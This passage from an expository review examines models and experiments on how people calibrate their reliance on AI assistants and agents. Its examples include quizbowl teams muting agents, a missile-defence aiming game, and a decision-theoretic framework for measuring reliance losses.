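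People delegated more when they thought the assistant was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. In a regression with both measured from 0 to 1, the coefficients were 1.92 for belief in the assistant's accuracy and −1.54 for self-confidence. If a right answer earns the same whoever gives it, a quantal response model predicts coefficients of equal size, because only the difference between the assistant's and the person's chances of being right matters. The estimates have standard errors of about 0.3, so they are compatible with this prediction. They also imply very noisy choices. Leaving aside differences between tasks, someone who thought the assistant was 50 percentage points more likely to be right than she was would delegate only about 70% of the time.

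### A gate based on confidence

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, give confidence a larger role. In their model, a person keeps her own answer when her confidence is above a threshold. Below it, she follows the AI with a probability equal to the rate at which the AI agrees with her when she is confident. For example, if the AI agrees with her in 80% of the cases where she is confident, she follows it in 80% of the cases where she isn't.

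An AI trained only to be right where people are weak may contradict them more often elsewhere, so they would ignore more of its good advice. Amin and colleagues therefore train two AI models, one to match people's judgement where they are confident and one to be accurate where they are not, and switch between them. On pictures of dog breeds and everyday objects, this raised the accuracy of the final decisions to 75.1%, compared with 70.9% with a single AI trained for teamwork and 69.1% with an ordinary one.

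The researchers estimated people's answers and confidence from 4,644 annotations of 500 images, but they used the model to simulate every decision to accept or reject advice. As with Heintzman and Williams's simulated operators, the result shows what would happen if people behaved as the model assumes. The simulated people also relied too little on the switching system, which was right 82.6% of the time on its own. They would have done better by always accepting its advice.

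The model also leaves out payoffs, so it predicts the same reliance for a spelling mistake as for a fault in the payment code unless the confidence threshold depends on the stakes.

### Two ways to lose payoff

A forecast of how often people rely on an agent doesn't show how much payoff they lose by relying badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss from relying at the wrong rate from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

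Suppose the engineer and the agent propose different fixes for 100 faults, and exactly one fix in each pair works. The agent's fix works 80% of the time on the 60 routine faults and 30% of the time on the 40 unusual ones. The engineer can tell which kind of fault she has, and each working fix earns 1 point. She follows the agent on 50 routine faults and 20 unusual ones.

| Quantity | Meaning | Points |
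|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always follow whichever side is better overall, here the agent | 60 |
| Rational benchmark | Follow the better side for each kind of fault | 76 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Follow the agent 70 times, as she did, but on the faults that suit it best | 72 |
| Actual result | What she earned | 62 |

Good judgement could add at most 16 points to the baseline, and Guo and colleagues measure losses as shares of that amount. She loses 4 points by relying on the agent 70 times instead of 60, a reliance loss of 25%. She loses another 10 by picking the wrong faults to rely on it for, a discrimination loss of 62.5%. If she had followed the agent on 60 faults chosen at random, her reliance loss would have been zero, but she would have averaged only 52 points.

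Researchers more often define over-reliance as accepting advice that turns out to be wrong, and under-reliance as rejecting advice that turns out to be right. By that standard, even an engineer who earned the full 76 points would have over-relied 12 times and under-relied 12 times. Guo and colleagues object that this definition confuses bad decisions with bad luck.

They reanalysed three earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little by overruling it, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions and followed the AI too often. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that this over-reliance stopped explanations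 from helping. In the reanalysis, it hurt people's performance very little, and most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and they did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no.

The size of these losses depends on how much the perfect decision-maker could have known. In the main analysis, she in effect knows which side was right when every case is unique, and this inflates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reported the same conclusions. The method also scores only the final answer, so an engineer who skips a difficult judgement to save effort looks the same as one who can't tell good advice from bad.

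### Experts and agents in a quiz tournament

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed the same people making both delegation and adoption decisions. They ran two tournaments of quizbowl, a team trivia game, in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. Over 24 matches, the teams made 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions.

Teams delegated while a moderator read clues aloud, from hard to easy. The first player to buzz answered for the team. A right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong one before the end of the question lost 5 and shut the whole team out of that question. Agents could buzz on their own, but between questions a team could mute an agent for the rest of the match.

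A team can also use a reliance threshold to decide whether to mute an agent. Agents were wrong on 29.4% of their buzzes and people on 20.0%. If every wrong buzz loses 5 points, an agent's buzz is worth about 5.6 points on average and a person's is worth 7. If we ignore the bonus questions that follow a right answer, a team should mute an average agent only if its own players would otherwise get to answer at least 80% of the questions on which the agent would buzz.

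Gor and colleagues instead compared the teams with an ideal policy that knows all the questions and the agents' behaviour in advance. Eight of the nine teams gained by muting agents, and teams achieved 79% of the ideal policy's gain. Only 9% of mutes came at the best moment, and 73% came too late. The other 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average. (The paper also says that the average mute came 3.4 questions early, which is inconsistent with these figures.) Muting late may be reasonable, because a team has no reason to mute an agent until it sees the agent fail.

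Teams could adopt an agent's answer on the bonus questions. Each team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave its final answer.

| Answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Better of the two agents, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

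Teams rarely misused the advice. When their first answer was right, they switched to an agent's wrong answer 1.7% of the time, which Gor and colleagues count as over-reliance. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an agent's right one, which counts as under-reliance. These labels depend on which answer turned out to be right, so they are open to Guo and colleagues' objection.

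Some of the errors came from the agents' confidence scores, which were nearly useless for deciding who was right when people and agents disagreed. Teams gave confidence as their reason for only 2.2% of revisions, and 52.3% of those were right. Their reason was usually agreement between the agents (54.8% of revisions, all of them right) or their own knowledge (35.0%, of which 92.4% were right).

When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but unbiased people might also keep their answer. Suppose each question has four equally tempting wrong answers, and people and agents make mistakes independently. Given the accuracies in the table, an answer backed by the team and one agent is three times as likely to be right as a different answer from the other agent, so keeping it is the better choice. The 64.5%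 counts only the cases where the team's answer was wrong. This argument is weaker if people and agents tended to make the same mistakes, which is possible because the question writers tried to make the questions hard for both.

The tournament data partly support a confidence gate. Teams with no answer, or little confidence in their own, adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time. But when the two agents disagreed, teams went from choosing the right one 27.1% of the time early on to 75.0% by the end. A model fitted to the early rounds would therefore have underestimated how well teams used the agents later.

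### Correcting a predictable agent

A model based only on an agent's accuracy can fail badly, as Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) found with a missile-defence game in *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours*. Thirty participants protected cities from falling missiles in 90-second rounds. An agent aimed the gun, but only the participant could fire it, and participants could take over the aiming at any time. In simulations without people, two of the agents hit about 70% of missiles and two hit about 30%. In each pair, one agent had a predictable error, such as always aiming above and to the right of the target, while the other's errors had no pattern.

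| Agent | Missiles destroyed | Seconds participant aimed | Trust, from 1 to 11 | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, predictable | 82% | 5.3 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Accurate, unpredictable | 72% | 10.6 | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| Inaccurate, predictable | 60% | 24.2 | 2.2 | 14.6 |
| Inaccurate, unpredictable | 58% | 27.7 | 2.2 | 15.5 |

Of the two accurate agents, participants trusted the predictable one more and spent half as long correcting it, which suggests that reliance doesn't depend only on accuracy.

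The effort of correcting may explain much of the gap. If an agent always aims too high and to the right, a participant can learn one small movement and repeat it. Five one-second corrections with the predictable agent and five two-second corrections with the unpredictable one would roughly produce the observed aiming times of 5 and 11 seconds, even though the participant overruled both agents equally often. The scores also fit this explanation. Compared with what the agents hit alone, participants added about 12 percentage points with the predictable agent but only about 2 with the unpredictable one, despite spending longer aiming. Daronnat and colleagues didn't report how many corrections people made, and they suggest counting them in future studies.

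Expected payoffs can account for this result if the model includes what people know about an agent's errors. Suppose two coding agents each succeed on 90% of faults, but one fails only on faults that involve time zones and the other fails at random. With the first agent, the engineer can fix the time-zone faults herself and accept the other fixes unread, for an average payoff of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7. With the second, her best option is to check every fix, for an average of 7.6. Her average payoff is therefore 1.1 higher per task with the predictable agent, although both are equally accurate.

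The workload ratings suggest that supervising an unpredictable agent is another burden. A person has to keep watching the agent even when she ends up leaving its aim alone, and the time she spends aiming doesn't include that effort. She may also dislike unpredictability for its own sake. To test this, researchers could have the two accurate agents aim and fire without help and let people choose between them. People would then have nothing to correct or supervise, so any remaining preference for the predictable agent would reflect something that accuracy-based payoffs leave out.

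In this experiment, participants destroyed 72% of missiles with the accurate but unpredictable agent, 60% with the predictable but inaccurate one, and 64% without any agent. Daronnat's thesis advises that designers can put transparency and consistency ahead of reliability, which goes further than these results support.

### Games and simpler predictors

A researcher who only wants to predict reliance might not need a game-theoretic model. In the engineer's case, a logistic regression of her choices on L gives the same forecast for L = 30 as the quantal response model, because her log-odds fall linearly as L rises. The regression doesn't require knowing what a fix is worth or how much effort it takes.

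The game model has an advantage over the regression when something changes that was constant in the data. Suppose the provider raises its fee from 1 to 2. At L = 10, this lowers D from 1 to 0, so the model predicts that she will accept 50% of fixes instead of 73%. The regression can't predict the effect of a new fee if the fee was 1 in every decision in its data. A fair comparison should therefore test both kinds of model on payoff changes that weren't in the data, as well as on more decisions of the same kind.

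Razin and Feigh compared regression with backward induction directly, but the regression that beat backward induction also used its prediction as an input, so the result favours combining the two. The other studies in this section don't settle which approach predicts better. Biswas and colleagues fitted their regressions to all the decisions and didn't test them on new ones. Amin and colleagues had no real reliance decisions to predict. Gor and colleagues predicted with 70% accuracy whether a team would choose an explanation, using only whether it contained quotations, but they didn't test that predictor against a payoff-based model.

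A useful predictor also has to beat a trivial rule. For quizbowl teams that were unsure of their answer, always predicting adoption would have been right 96.3% of the time, so a model with 95% accuracy there would do worse than that rule. Measures of fit can also mislead. Daronnat and colleagues report a regression that explains 91.5% of the variation in trust ratings, but in the same analysis age alone explains 68.6%, although its correlation with trust was only 0.08. The regressions probably had no constant term, in which case just predicting ratings above zero would raise the percentage explained.

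Predictors are also hard to compare across studies because researchers measure different things. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found no agreed definition or metric. Twenty of the experiments used novices and seven used a simulated AI, so a model fitted to their data might not predict how an experienced engineer relies on a working agent.

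### Averages and individuals

A model can predict the average reliance rate correctly and still predict individual choices poorly. Suppose half of a company's engineers believe that p is 0.95, the other half believe that it is 0.75, and all of them almost always choose what is best given their belief. At L = 10, the first half accept nearly every fix and the second half accept almost none, so the average is 50%. A model of one typical engineer who believes that p is 0.85 also predicts 50%, but it predicts any particular engineer's choices no better than a coin toss.

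The same model can also mispredict the average acceptance rate when the payoffs change. If L rises to 20, the more trusting engineers still accept and the others still refuse, so the average stays at 50%. The model predicts only 18% for its typical engineer, who has a precision of 1.

The experiments suggest that such differences exist. In Biswas and colleagues' study, people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation initially estimated the assistant's accuracy about 8 points higher. In the quizbowl tournaments, some strong teams relied on the agents too little and some weak ones too much, and a team's skill at answering questions didn't predict its skill at using agents. Nine teams made those decisions, so they show even less about how a single player would choose.

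To show that a model predicts individuals, researchers have to fit it to a person's earlier decisions and test it on her later ones. If the model is meant for new users, they also have to test it on people whose data they left out of the fitting. Both tests are difficult with short records. If an engineer accepts 73% of fixes in the long run, her acceptance rate over 20 decisions could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Researchers often compromise by estimating how beliefs and precision vary across a group, then adjusting the estimate for each person as her record grows.

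In the inspection game, an accurate forecast of average behavior is enough for a provider that can't tell its customers apart, but an aid that decides when to contradict a particular operator needs a forecast of that operator's behavior.
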